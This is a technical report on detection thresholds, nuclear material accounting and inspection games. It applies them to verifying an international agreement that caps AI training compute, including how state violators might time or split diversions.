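An inspector is unlikely to know how far a suspected violator has got. It can still estimate the hazard, meaning the chance that the window closes in the next period if it has not closed already. With one reading to come and a hazard *h*, the threshold in the example, stated as odds, is

0.75/(2.25 + 6.75h).

This gives 25% for a hazard of zero, 20% for a hazard of 10%, 15% for 30% and 12% for 50%. Once the hazard reaches two thirds, the inspector should not wait for another reading. A suspicious reading would triple the odds of a violation, but by then two thirds of violators would have finished, so the odds of a violation that the inspector could still stop would be no higher than before.

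If the hazard is the same every month and there is no final date, the inspector cannot infer from the time elapsed how close the end is, so the threshold stays constant. It is about 30% for a monthly hazard of 10% and just under 16% for a monthly hazard of 30%.

The inspector may still learn that it has no time left to wait, for example if a source reports that the model will be finished within days of the earliest possible response. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) derives the best rule for a random deadline with a constant hazard, when the decision-maker knows when it has received its final observation. The rule uses a "running" threshold while more observations may come and a "terminal" threshold after the final one. The terminal threshold depends only on the priors and costs. In the inspector's example, the running threshold would be about 30% and the terminal threshold about 10%.

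A change in the estimated hazard can therefore justify a response without any new evidence of a violation. Suppose analysts put the probability of a violation at 24% and see no fixed deadline. If they think a violator would have a 10% chance of finishing each month, they should wait. If they then discover that the site could hold three times as many chips as they had assumed, and raise the hazard to 30%, they should respond at once, even though they are no more certain that the site is a data centre.

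The hazard can also fall, for example when a violator might be attempting either a small training run that is about to finish or a large one that will take much longer. If the hazard is 50% this month and 10% next month, with two readings to come, the threshold is 12% now, 20% next month and 10% at the last useful moment. Frazier and Yu's theorem does not cover this case, because it requires that the deadline not become less urgent.

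Ludkovski and Sezer point out that when information arrives in separate pieces, the absence of news is also evidence. If a breakout would be visible to the inspector, each month without one lowers the odds of a violation by a proportion equal to the hazard, even before the inspector looks at any readings. If a breakout would be invisible, the odds of a violation stay the same, but the odds that the inspector can still stop it fall by the same proportion. Campbell and colleagues prove that in their problem the best rule is the same whether or not the decision-maker can see the deadline pass.

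### Late false alarms

A falling threshold has a political drawback. Late in the window, the inspector will accuse some states on evidence it would have ignored a few months earlier. An innocent state that is accused will see this as a change in the standard of proof.

Suppose, in the case with a 10% monthly hazard, that the inspector starts with a 10% probability of a violation and has five readings to come. Under the falling threshold, a complier has a 13.0% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, compared with 8.6% if the threshold stayed at 30%. The entire difference comes from the final reading, where five out of six alarms are false.

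In return, the inspector stops 67% of violations instead of 59%. With the assumed costs, this reduces its expected loss from 0.44 to 0.41, a fairly small gain for a rule that governments might find hard to defend. If late false alarms do extra political harm, the inspector should include that harm in F. Tripling F at the last useful moment would raise the threshold at that moment to 25%, so the inspector would no longer respond to the borderline cases.

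The parties could also agree in advance on the whole schedule and on a limit to the false alarm probability over the full window. An accused state could then check that the inspector had followed the schedule. Responding with a mild measure would reduce the harm from the extra alarms, but only if the measure worked quickly enough. A site visit followed by two months of argument about sanctions would be too slow if sanctions had to start immediately to work.

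### A violator that knows the schedule

A violator that knows the inspector is more tolerant at first could do its most visible work, such as moving chips and staff, early and avoid visible activity later. The inspector keeps the earlier evidence, which limits the benefit of this strategy. Two suspicious readings that fall short of the threshold in the second month still count in the fifth, when the threshold is lower.

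A violator would probably do better to mislead the inspector about when the project started and how fast it is moving, since the violator knows both and the inspector has to estimate them. In the case with the 24% probability, if the violator could make a project with a 30% hazard look like one with a 10% hazard, it would gain at least another month.

An inspector can protect itself by basing its schedule on the fastest breakout it considers plausible, but it will then respond too early to slower projects and raise more false alarms. Better information about the violator's pace reduces these errors, so counting the chips at a suspected site may be as useful to an inspector as further evidence that the site is a data centre.

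Under permanent monitoring, the inspector usually has no single start date from which to count down to a deadline. At any time, the last useful moment to act may be near for a violation that began six months ago and far off for one that began last week. If a violation is equally likely to start in any month, these cases average out, and a constant threshold like the one in Shiryaev's rule becomes reasonable again, though it should be lower than it would be without a deadline. A threshold that falls over time makes more sense when the inspector can date the possible start, for instance to the month when a shipment of chips disappeared.

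## One large violation or many small ones

The tests described so far assume that a violation, once begun, affects every reading in the same way. But a violator can often choose between an abrupt violation, made in one or a few large steps, and a protracted one, made in many small steps. Most of the theory about this choice comes from nuclear safeguards, where a thief can remove several kilograms of plutonium in a week or a few grams a day for years.

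### Keeping accounts of plutonium

A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, keeps accounts of its plutonium much as a shop does of its stock. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period, adds what comes in and subtracts what goes out. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The operator then measures what is actually there, and the difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

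MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

With perfect measurements, any positive MUF would mean that plutonium had left the plant without a record. In practice, measurement errors make the MUF differ from zero even when nothing is missing, so the inspector raises an alarm only above some threshold. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out. Systematic errors repeat, as when an instrument reads 1% high until someone recalibrates it.

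The inspector can draw up this balance once a year or once a week. Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), showed that weekly balances do not help against a thief who chooses the pattern of theft that is worst for the inspector, even though they show a loss sooner and each one covers less material.

### Why the total is the safest test

Suppose a thief wants to take plutonium over two periods. The measurement errors in the two periods are independent and have the same standard deviation, and the thief wants to take three times that amount in total. The inspector can test the total of the two MUFs, or test each period's MUF separately with a stricter threshold. Both tests below have an overall false alarm probability of 5%.

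| Test | Detection if the thief takes everything in one period | Detection if the thief takes half in each |
|---|---|---|
| Total of both periods | 68% | 68% |
| Each period separately | 86% | 54% |

Testing the total guarantees a 68% detection probability, because the total is the same however the thief divides the theft. No other test can guarantee more. If the thief takes equal amounts each time, the likelihood ratio depends only on the total, so a test of the total is best, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Any test that detects a sudden theft more often must therefore detect an evenly divided one less often.

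The same argument works for any number of periods and for correlated errors. In the worst pattern, the thief then takes somewhat more in periods whose errors contribute more to the uncertainty of the total. The best test against that pattern still adds up all the MUFs and leaves out the interim balances.

An inspector who follows this advice cannot raise an alarm until the last period is over. *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984) translates the aims of the IAEA's model agreement into a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection. Waiting for the total helps with the probability of detection, while testing every interim balance helps with the time to detection.

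### A model plant in Karlsruhe

In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) measured this conflict on a model plant at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. The plant handles ten tonnes of plutonium a year and holds about 450 kg at any time. They simulated 60 periods of five working days each and assumed that the operator reports its measurements honestly. Every test had an overall false alarm probability of 5%.

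They compared six tests. One was the Neyman–Pearson test for an inspector who knows the loss pattern in advance, which gives an upper limit on what any test can achieve. Two used the original MUFs, one checking their running total and the other a cumulative sum that resets at zero. The other three used transformed values, each of which is a MUF minus the amount predicted from earlier MUFs. One of these checked each transformed value separately, another applied a cumulative sum test to them, and the third was a "power-one" test, which eventually detects any constant loss but may never raise a false alarm.

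The thief takes 50 kg in one of nine patterns, which form three groups. The three patterns in each group have different starting dates, and the ranges below cover those dates. A tenth pattern spreads the loss evenly over all 60 periods.

| Periods in which the thief takes the 50 kg | Running total of MUFs | Each transformed value separately | Cumulative sum of transformed values | Power-one test |
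|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of six | 6–9% | over 99% | over 99% | 98–99% |
| Eight, one in every five | 6–9% | 55–77% | at least 94% | 81–99% |
| 40 in a row | 6–12% | 25–39% | at least 96% | 79–99% |
| All 60 | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The tests on transformed values detect nearly every theft in two blocks, but when the theft is spread evenly they do no better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. Even the Neyman–Pearson test detects only 9% of thefts spread evenly. If the thief takes 500 kg evenly, the Neyman–Pearson test detects 94% of thefts and the cumulative sum of the original MUFs does about as well, but the cumulative sum of transformed values still detects only 26%.

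### The error that never averages out

The systematic error explains most of this contrast. Avenhaus and colleagues assume that nobody recalibrates the instruments during the 60 periods. The largest error is a constant one of about 1% in measuring the plutonium entering the plant. About 15 tonnes enter over the 60 periods, so this error comes to about 150 kg. With the smaller errors added, the total error has a standard deviation of 154 kg, so a loss of 50 kg is hard to detect.

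A longer record does not help. A theft of 50 kg spread evenly over the periods adds 0.83 kg to each period's MUF, while the constant error has a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg per period. With more periods at the same rate of theft, the total stolen and the standard deviation of the total constant error grow in the same proportion. If the operator recalibrated every instrument after each period, the standard deviation of the total would fall to about 21 kg, and the test of the total would detect the same 50 kg theft 78% of the time.

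The transformation works because the first few MUFs give a rough estimate of the constant error, and subtracting that estimate leaves mainly random errors. Over six periods, these amount to only about 3.4 kg, compared with the 25 kg that the thief takes in one block. But a constant loss that starts with the first balance looks exactly like a constant measurement error, so the transformation subtracts it too.

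A thief therefore has to start when the record starts and keep stealing at the same rate. If the thief takes the 50 kg over the first 40 periods and then stops, the cumulative sum of transformed values almost always raises an alarm, because the MUFs then drop below the level predicted from earlier periods. The alarm comes on average in period 49 or 50, which is useful for an investigation but too late to prevent the theft.

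Thefts in blocks set off an alarm much sooner, on average two to five periods after they begin. By then the thief has taken roughly 10 to 20 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, enough that a state might be able to make a bomb, so the alarm may still come too late to prevent the theft of that much.

### Running two tests at once

The obvious remedy is to use one test for each kind of theft. Avenhaus and colleagues recommend combining a test on the cumulative MUF with one on transformed values. Barry Jones of British Nuclear Fuels had a similar answer to Avenhaus and Jaech in the 1980s. He proposed running two cumulative sum tests side by side, one tuned to abrupt losses and the other to protracted ones. In *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, he called frequent accounting "vastly superior" to conventional accounting for both. The Karlsruhe figures support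 him on abrupt losses. Frequent balances help with protracted losses if they lead the operator to find and correct systematic errors, but they cannot raise the detection probability that the total already guarantees.

US regulations also require both kinds of check. A rule reproduced by FindLaw requires plants with the most sensitive material to have a test with at least a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, an abrupt loss of five "formula kilograms". The plants must also analyse trends in the results for signs of a pattern of losses.

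Each additional test, like each repeated check, adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall false alarm probability at 5% across 60 independent balances, an inspector would have to raise the threshold for each one from 1.6 to 3.1 standard deviations, and would then miss small losses. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* (2014), give this as the reason more frequent balances reduce the chance of detecting a protracted loss.

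With only two tests, the reduction in detection probability is small. Suppose a test of the yearly total has a 95% chance of detecting a given loss at a 5% false alarm probability. If the inspector splits that 5% evenly between this test and a second one, the first still has a 91% chance of detecting the loss.

The sacrifice is much larger when the inspector adds all the available data. In *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012) simulated a plant with seven tanks. The inspector could use three ordinary material balances, the records of individual tanks, or everything together, with a 5% false alarm probability per 30-day period.

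| Data used | Large loss from one tank | Very large loss spread over all tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Three material balances | 50% | 95% |
| Everything together | 85% | 32% |
| Records of the affected tank only | 99% | 5% |

Each narrow test is excellent against one loss and poor against the other. The combined test is never the best, but an inspector that does not know where the thief will steal might prefer it to a narrow test, because its worst result is 32%, compared with 5% for the narrow tests. The ordinary balances have a better worst result, at 50%.

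An inspector can also infer the pattern from the data. Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, tested every unbroken run of balances within a record, from single periods to the whole. A record of 25 balances contains 325 such runs. Testing them all increases false alarms, though by less than a factor of 325 because overlapping runs share most of their data, and the exact increase is hard to calculate. They therefore combined the results into a single score and used simulations to set a threshold with a 5% false alarm probability. The test then detected a sudden loss of three standard deviations in one period 53% of the time. An inspector that knew in advance which period to check would have detected it about 92% of the time.

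### A thief who knows the calendar

Deciding once a year creates another weakness, because a thief can split the loss between two years. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, consider a loss that a yearly test would detect 95% of the time if it fell within one year. If the thief starts in month 7 and finishes in month 18, each yearly test covers half of the loss and has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, so the chance of at least one alarm is 75%.

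A cumulative sum test that continues from year to year, with an average of 20 years between false alarms, detects this theft 79% of the time. Its larger advantage is against sudden thefts. If the thief takes half as much in a single month, the cumulative sum test detects it 96% of the time, while the yearly test detects it only 50% of the time. In one simulation, running both tests with the same overall false alarm rate raised the detection probability for the theft across two years to 88%.

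A moving total over the last twelve months would do even better, at 95%, but only because this theft also lasts twelve months, which the inspector would have to know beforehand. In general, no test is best against all patterns.

### Watching how a violation happens

The accounts show how much material is missing and when, but not how the thief took it. Process monitoring, which uses the operator's own records of temperatures, flows and liquid levels, can supply some of that information. Frey, Bakel and colleagues (2011), in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, examine a way to remove 8 kg of plutonium over 90 working days. The operator deliberately leaves some fuel undissolved, so that plutonium ends up in the discarded metal casings. Material accounting would probably miss such a slow loss in a large plant. But the operator would have to make large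 changes to the temperature, the acid concentration or the reaction time, which ordinary instruments would easily detect.

The advantage depends on guessing the method and on the operator's honesty. Most of these instruments belong to the plant, and Burr and colleagues note that inspectors do not yet have a way to authenticate the data from them. A thief could also disguise the theft by draining plutonium solution from a tank and replacing it with another liquid of the same density. The level and density readings would stay normal until somebody measured the plutonium concentration.

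Another weakness of tests that learn what is normal is that a violation already under way during training would become part of the normal pattern. Process monitoring needs such a training period, and Burr and Hamada suggest using the same period to improve the estimates of measurement error.

### When a violator should hurry

Slow cheating leaves weaker traces, but it takes longer and gives the inspector more readings before the breakout. A simple calculation shows which effect is stronger. Suppose the violator spreads a fixed amount of forbidden activity evenly over *D* months. The inspector gets one reading a month, with independent errors, and needs *L* months to respond, so only the first D − L readings are useful. Let *S* be the number of standard deviations by which the whole violation would shift a single reading. The useful readings then separate violation from compliance by

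d = S√(D − L)/D.

If the violator finishes within the response lag *L*, there are no useful readings and the separation *d* is zero. As the violation's duration *D* increases beyond *L*, *d* grows until *D* = 2*L* and then shrinks, so the worst plan for the violator takes exactly twice as long as the response lag.

The table uses S = 10, a lag of two months and a 5% false alarm probability over the whole window. The inspector has the advantage of knowing when a violation would start and how long it would last. The last column adds a 2% chance in each useful month that an informant reveals the violation.

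| Duration of the violation | Useful readings | Detection in time | Detection in time, with informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 1 | 95% | 96% |
| 4 months | 2 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 months | 4 | 95% | 96% |
| 12 months | 10 | 84% | 87% |
| 24 months | 22 | 62% | 76% |
| 48 months | 46 | 41% | 77% |

A violator that can finish in two months should do so. One that needs at least three months should go slowly, though it gains little from taking more than two years if informants are a risk.

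The violator has to act abruptly when its gain depends on meeting a deadline, such as finishing before the agreement ends or before a rival gets ahead. If it must finish within a year, even its best slow plan fails 84% of the time, so its only good option is to finish before the inspector can respond. If it can't do that, the agreement probably deters it.

A faster response removes that option. With a lag of one month, a two-month violation produces one useful reading, enough to detect it more than 99% of the time. The chance of detecting a 12-month violation rises only from 84% to 87%. Against slow violations, better measurements help more than a faster response. If constant errors dominate, as in the Karlsruhe plant, and the violation starts when the record does, the separation falls faster as the violation slows down, and a violator gains more from going slowly than the table suggests.

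### Does this carry over to AI training?

An inspector could keep similar accounts for a declared data centre by comparing the computation its chips performed with the work the operator declared. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If the error in the accounts has a constant standard deviation of 1% of the total, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for the year, a test with a 5% false alarm probability would detect a diversion of that size only 26% of the time.

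How much this matters depends on the cap. The undetected computation would be 13 times the lowest strict limit (10^24 operations per run) in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, but only about an eightieth of the highest (10^27). Slow diversion is therefore a much more serious threat to an agreement with a low cap, which needs far more accurate accounts.

Delay also hurts a slow violator more in AI than in plutonium theft. A run of 10^26 operations would take this site 29 days if it used all its chips. With 1% of them, a diversion that might stay within the measurement error, it would take almost eight years. Plutonium taken eight years ago is still usable in a weapon, but a model that takes eight years to train would probably be obsolete long before it was finished. For large runs, this should push violators towards abrupt violations.

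Small thefts of plutonium also add up to a bomb, but a hundred separate small models are not equivalent to one model trained with a hundred times the computation. Training the small models may still teach their developers a good deal about how to train the large one. The computation does add up if the violator trains one model in stages, saving it after each stage and continuing later. A cap that counted each stage as a separate run would allow this, so the agreement would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including the computation used to train any earlier model it was built from.

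The violator could also divide a run between sites to avoid the long wait. If 100 data centres of this size each diverted 1% of their chips, together they could finish the run in about 29 days, provided that they could exchange data fast enough. The diversion at each site would be only one standard deviation of the measurement error. But Avenhaus and Jaech's argument applies to divisions in space as well as in time, so the inspector should add up the accounts of all the sites. If the sites' errors are independent, the total diversion is ten standard deviations, and the inspector is practically certain to find it. But if every site uses the same type of meter and shares the same 1% error, the total is still only one standard deviation, so adding up the accounts doesn't help. An inspectorate would therefore have good reason to use meters of different designs, calibrated separately.

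None of these accounts covers an undeclared data centre, where the inspector has no opening balance or list of declared work and has to rely on outside signs such as power use and missing chips. The choice between fast and slow still matters, because a small hidden site gives off weaker signs but takes longer to finish the same run.

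## Timing inspections against a violator who wants delay

An inspector that cannot watch a site continuously has to choose when to visit, and a violator can time its violation around the visits. Game theorists have modelled this problem in two ways. In the first, the harm grows steadily until the inspector finds the violation. In the second, the inspector gains only by finding the violation within a fixed time.

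### How quickly nuclear inspectors have to act

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets a significant quantity for each nuclear material, which is the amount that might be enough for a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). It also estimates the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal bomb parts. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude the time for transport and final assembly.

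| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Earlier timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in unirradiated compounds, such as fresh reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the goals in the last column from an earlier edition of the glossary. They guided how often inspectors visited a plant, and the agency could relax them for states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities. The 2022 edition no longer lists them among its safeguards concepts. It describes detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon.

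The figures go back to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts. It decided that the agency's legal objective, the "timely detection" of diversion, needed four numbers: a significant quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability. In 1977 it proposed values for all four as provisional, nonbinding guidelines. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the guidelines call for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false alarm probability below 5%.

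The agency could not meet those targets for a single significant quantity at large plants, so it adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Kuperman and colleagues estimate that the smallest loss the agency could detect while meeting both error targets is 246 kg of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs. They also warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore alarms or switch them off, which would lower the probability of detection.

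Cochran criticises the time limits because a state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. He considers the conversion time of 7–10 days realistic, because in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. For low-enriched uranium, he thinks even the estimated conversion time may be an overestimate, since a state with a small hidden enrichment plant might need only weeks or months.

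Meeting the goals would not solve the problem either. The agency's staff have to report to its governing board, the board has to report to the UN Security Council, and diplomacy then needs time to work. This response lag is longer than the conversion time for metal, so there is no response window. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of such material. This restriction would lengthen the breakout time, which changing the inspection schedule cannot do.

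### One hidden inspection

In 1982 Diamond published a model of a machine that may fail at the worst possible moment. The model also describes a violator that wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. In this model, a year ends with a thorough inspection that finds any violation. Before then, the inspector can make one hidden inspection at a time it chooses, and the violator chooses when to start the violation.

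If the violator could predict the time of the inspection, the best time to inspect would be mid-year. The violator would start either on the first day or just after the visit, and either way would go undetected for six months. The inspector does better by choosing the time at random.

To find the right probabilities, let the year have length 1 and let h(t) be the probability density of an inspection at time *t*. Suppose that the violator considers starting slightly later than *t*. It loses that short delay from its undetected time. In return, it gains if the inspection happens to fall within the delay, because the inspection then finds nothing and the violation lasts until the end of the year, a time of 1 − t. The two effects cancel when

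h(t) × (1 − t) = 1, so h(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The probability that the inspection has taken place by time *t* is then −ln(1 − t), which reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The inspector therefore never comes later than about seven and a half months into the year. A violator that starts at any point before then stays undetected for an average of 1/e of the year (0.37, or 4.4 months).

The violator also has to randomise, because an inspector that knew the starting date would inspect immediately afterwards. It starts violating on the first day with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time before the last possible inspection.

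This works only if the inspection is hidden. In a related game, the violator can see each inspection and decide afterwards whether to start. Avenhaus and Krieger show that *k* inspections then limit the average undetected time to 1/(k + 1) of the year, and that the inspector can space them evenly. One visible inspection gives an average of six months again, so hiding it shortens the undetected time by 1.6 months. An AI inspectorate could hide a check of power data but would struggle to hide a visit to a data centre.

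### An inspection that can be wrong

Rothenstein and Zamir add inspection errors to Diamond's game, with industrial pollution as their example. The inspection misses an existing violation with probability β and raises a false alarm with probability α if there has been no violation yet. After any alarm, both sides learn whether it was justified. The violator doesn't notice an inspection that raises no alarm.

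After a false alarm, the violator knows that the inspector has used its only inspection. No violation can then be detected before the end of the year, so the violator starts at once to make the undetected violation last as long as possible. An inspector could remove this advantage by allowing itself another hidden inspection after each false alarm, but the model does not include that option.

The errors change both sides of the earlier condition. Starting after the inspection instead of before it now gains less, because the inspection might have missed the violation anyway. Planning to start later also costs less, because a false alarm may already have led the violator to start. If H(t) is the probability that the inspection has taken place by time *t*, the condition becomes

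(1 − β)(1 − t)h(t) = 1 − αH(t).

Solving it gives the latest time for an inspection, τ, and the violator's average undetected time, V:

τ = 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − β)/α)

V = [α + (1 − β)(1 − α)(1 − τ)]/(1 − β + α).

| False alarm probability α | Miss probability β | Average time undetected (years) | No inspection after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
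| 5% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Misses lengthen the undetected time much more than false alarms do, partly because only delay matters in this game and a violation is certain to occur, so a false alarm does no harm except to inform the violator. If the inspector could choose its test, and the compliance and violation curves were three standard deviations apart, a false alarm probability of about 15% would minimize the delay. An inspector that also cares about harm to compliers should choose a lower probability.

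A model needs to include penalties to show whether the inspected party would violate at all. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) study two inspections a year. The inspector fixes the dates in advance, while the violator sees each inspection happen and decides step by step. If each inspection has a 10% chance of missing a violation and there are no false alarms, the party complies when the penalty is at least as large as the gain from 4.3 months of undetected violation. If each inspection also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which harms the party by as much as it would gain from one month of undetected violation, the required penalty rises by less than two days' worth of that gain. They conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning inspection dates.

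### Detection within a critical time

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) defines the critical time as the longest the inspector can take to detect a violation and still meet the agreement's aims. The idea comes from the IAEA's conversion times. The inspector wins if it detects the violation within the critical time and loses otherwise, even if it detects the violation soon afterwards.

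The year consists of *L* periods, each as long as the critical time. The party can violate at the start of any period, and only an inspection at the end of that period is in time. The inspector spreads *k* inspections at random over the periods, so each period has a *k*/*L* chance of being inspected. If an inspection misses a violation with probability β, the inspector detects a violation in time with probability (1 − β)*k*/*L*.

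As before, an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator, and detection, if it is timely, costs it *b*. Without false alarms, a complier gets 0 and a violator expects 1 − (1 − β)(k/L)(1 + b). The party complies if that is negative, so deterrence requires

k/L > 1/[(1 − β)(1 + b)].

The right-hand side does not contain the critical time, so the inspector has to check the same share of periods however long the critical time is. Halving the critical time doubles the number of periods in a year, and therefore the number of inspections needed. The table gives the smallest number of inspections a year that deters a violation.

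| Critical time | b = 4, misses 10% | b = 1, misses 10% | b = 4, misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 month | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 week | 12 | 29 | 21 |

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, even inspecting every period does not deter violations. This happens, for example, when inspections miss half of all violations and the penalty is no larger than the gain.

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the formula to a museum. A thief needs fifteen minutes and would lose three times as much by being caught as he would gain from the theft. A twelve-hour night has 48 quarter-hours, and the watchman should be present in at least a quarter of them, which means about twelve rounds at random times.

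Under an AI agreement, the critical time should be the response window, which is the breakout time minus the time governments need to respond. Suppose a secret training run takes six months. If governments need two months to respond, the window is four months. If they need five, the window is one month, and the inspector has to visit four times as often to deter the same violator. A faster response can therefore replace many inspections.

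### When false alarms add up

A short critical time requires many inspections, and each one can raise a false alarm. In an example from the same monograph, a violator's gain and its penalty are both 19 times the harm that a false alarm does to a complier. Inspections miss 6% of violations and raise false alarms 25% of the time. If the year has 50 periods, deterrence takes 33 inspections, compared with 27 if there were no false alarms. If the year has 120 periods, no number of inspections deters. After 66 inspections, a complier expects to have lost about as much from false alarms as a violator would expect to lose if it were certain to be inspected in time.

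This result depends on the model's assumption that a violator suffers no further false alarms after its violation, so violating early also lets it escape them. If inspections and their false alarms continue after the violation, 65 inspections in 120 periods are enough to deter. The result also uses a false alarm probability of 25%, which is very high. Even so, the advice to ignore false alarms seems safe only when inspections are few.

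### Inspections that run out

In the critical-time game above, both sides plan at the start of the year, whereas the violator in Dresher's test-ban game can count the inspections that remain. Modellers solve games like Dresher's by working backwards from the last period.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds and gains 1 if it catches the violator. If it still has its inspection in the second period, the other side complies then and the payoff is 0. If it has already used the inspection, the other side violates safely and the payoff is −1. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are therefore:

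| | Other side waits | Other side violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

If *p* is the probability of inspecting now, the inspector gets −p on average when the other side waits and p − (1 − p) when it violates now. The inspector does best by making these equal, which happens at p = 1/3. The other side also violates in the first period with probability 1/3, and the inspector's average payoff is −1/3. If the inspection were hidden, the inspector could choose either period with equal probability and get 0 on average. When the other side can see the inspection, the inspector has to save it more often than not, because using it in the first period leaves the second unprotected.

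Longer games have the same problem. Suppose a game lasts twelve months, the inspector has three inspections that never miss, and the penalty is four times the gain from a successful violation. If the inspections are hidden, they deter the violator, because they cover a quarter of the months and deterrence requires only a fifth. If the violator can see and count them, the formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* gives the violator an average gain of 22% of the value of a successful violation. With six visible inspections, the average gain falls below 1%, but it reaches zero only when the inspector can check every month. Even if the inspector commits to its random schedule in advance, the violator complies only while inspections remain.

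An AI agreement that granted each side a fixed annual number of site visits would have this weakness. The inspector could instead make a separate random draw each month, with a 25% chance of a visit. The inspected party could then learn nothing about the next visit by watching past ones, and it would comply as it does when inspections are hidden. However, the number of visits would vary, and about one year in thirty would have none.

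Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to several violations with different rewards. For example, a thief might need several thefts to collect enough material for a bomb, with the last one bringing the largest reward. The game ends when an inspection catches the violator. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best strategy depends only on the numbers of periods and inspections left. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know how many violations it has missed, which it usually has no way to find out.

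In a game with three periods, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain, a violator that needs a single step can expect half the value of success. If it needs two steps in separate periods and only the second brings a reward, it can expect a quarter, even though the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. Rules that force a violator to take more steps, each visible to an inspection, can therefore reduce cheating without extra inspections.

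### Steady harm or a sharp cut-off

A schedule that works well when harm grows steadily can fail completely when a violation must be found by a deadline. Suppose the inspector has one hidden inspection, followed by the thorough one at the end of the year, and must find a violation within three months of its start. The table compares Diamond's schedule with one that is equally likely to inspect at the end of the third, sixth or ninth month. Each figure assumes the violation starts on the date that is worst for the inspector by that measure.

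| Schedule | Average time undetected | Chance of detection within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond's | 4.4 months | 0% |
| End of month 3, 6 or 9 | 6 months | 33% |

Under Diamond's schedule, a violator can start just after the latest date on which an interim inspection could fall, 4.4 months before the final inspection. The schedule is acceptable when each month of violation does the same harm, but useless against a violation that needs only three months to complete.

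The assumption of steady harm fits a violator that keeps running a banned model or smuggling chips well. The critical-time games fit a secret training run better, because it does its harm only once the model is finished.

Uncertainty about the length of the response window replaces a sharp cut-off with a gradually rising chance of finding a violation too late. If every length up to a year were equally likely, that chance would rise in proportion to the delay. On average, harm would again build up at a steady rate, and Diamond's schedule would limit the chance of a late finding to 37%, provided the violator was as uncertain as the inspector. A violator that knows it needs only three months can wait until the last possible inspection has passed. This is another reason for an AI inspectorate to plan for the fastest breakout it considers plausible.

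## What evidence an AI agreement would produce

An inspector can use these models only if it knows the error rates of its evidence. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check compliance with an AI agreement but have measured error rates for very few of them.

### How each source can fail

| Source | Possible cause of a false alarm | Possible cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Lost records, unrecorded resales, scrapped chips | Smuggled chips |
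| Inspections of declared data centres | Counting errors, incomplete paperwork | A violation at an undeclared site |
| Satellite images and power records | A cryptocurrency mine, smelter or other look-alike | A small or disguised site |
| Security features built into chips | A fault, or permitted work that resembles a violation | Chips whose security the owner has broken |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Permitted work that resembles training | Disguised work, or a diversion within the measurement error |
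| Whistleblowers and interviews | Mistaken or invented allegations | Loyal staff, or staff who know too little |
| National intelligence | A rumour or a misread message | Good secrecy |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups most of these sources into six layers of verification. It describes the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as unclear, and predicts that states could get around the chip-based layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

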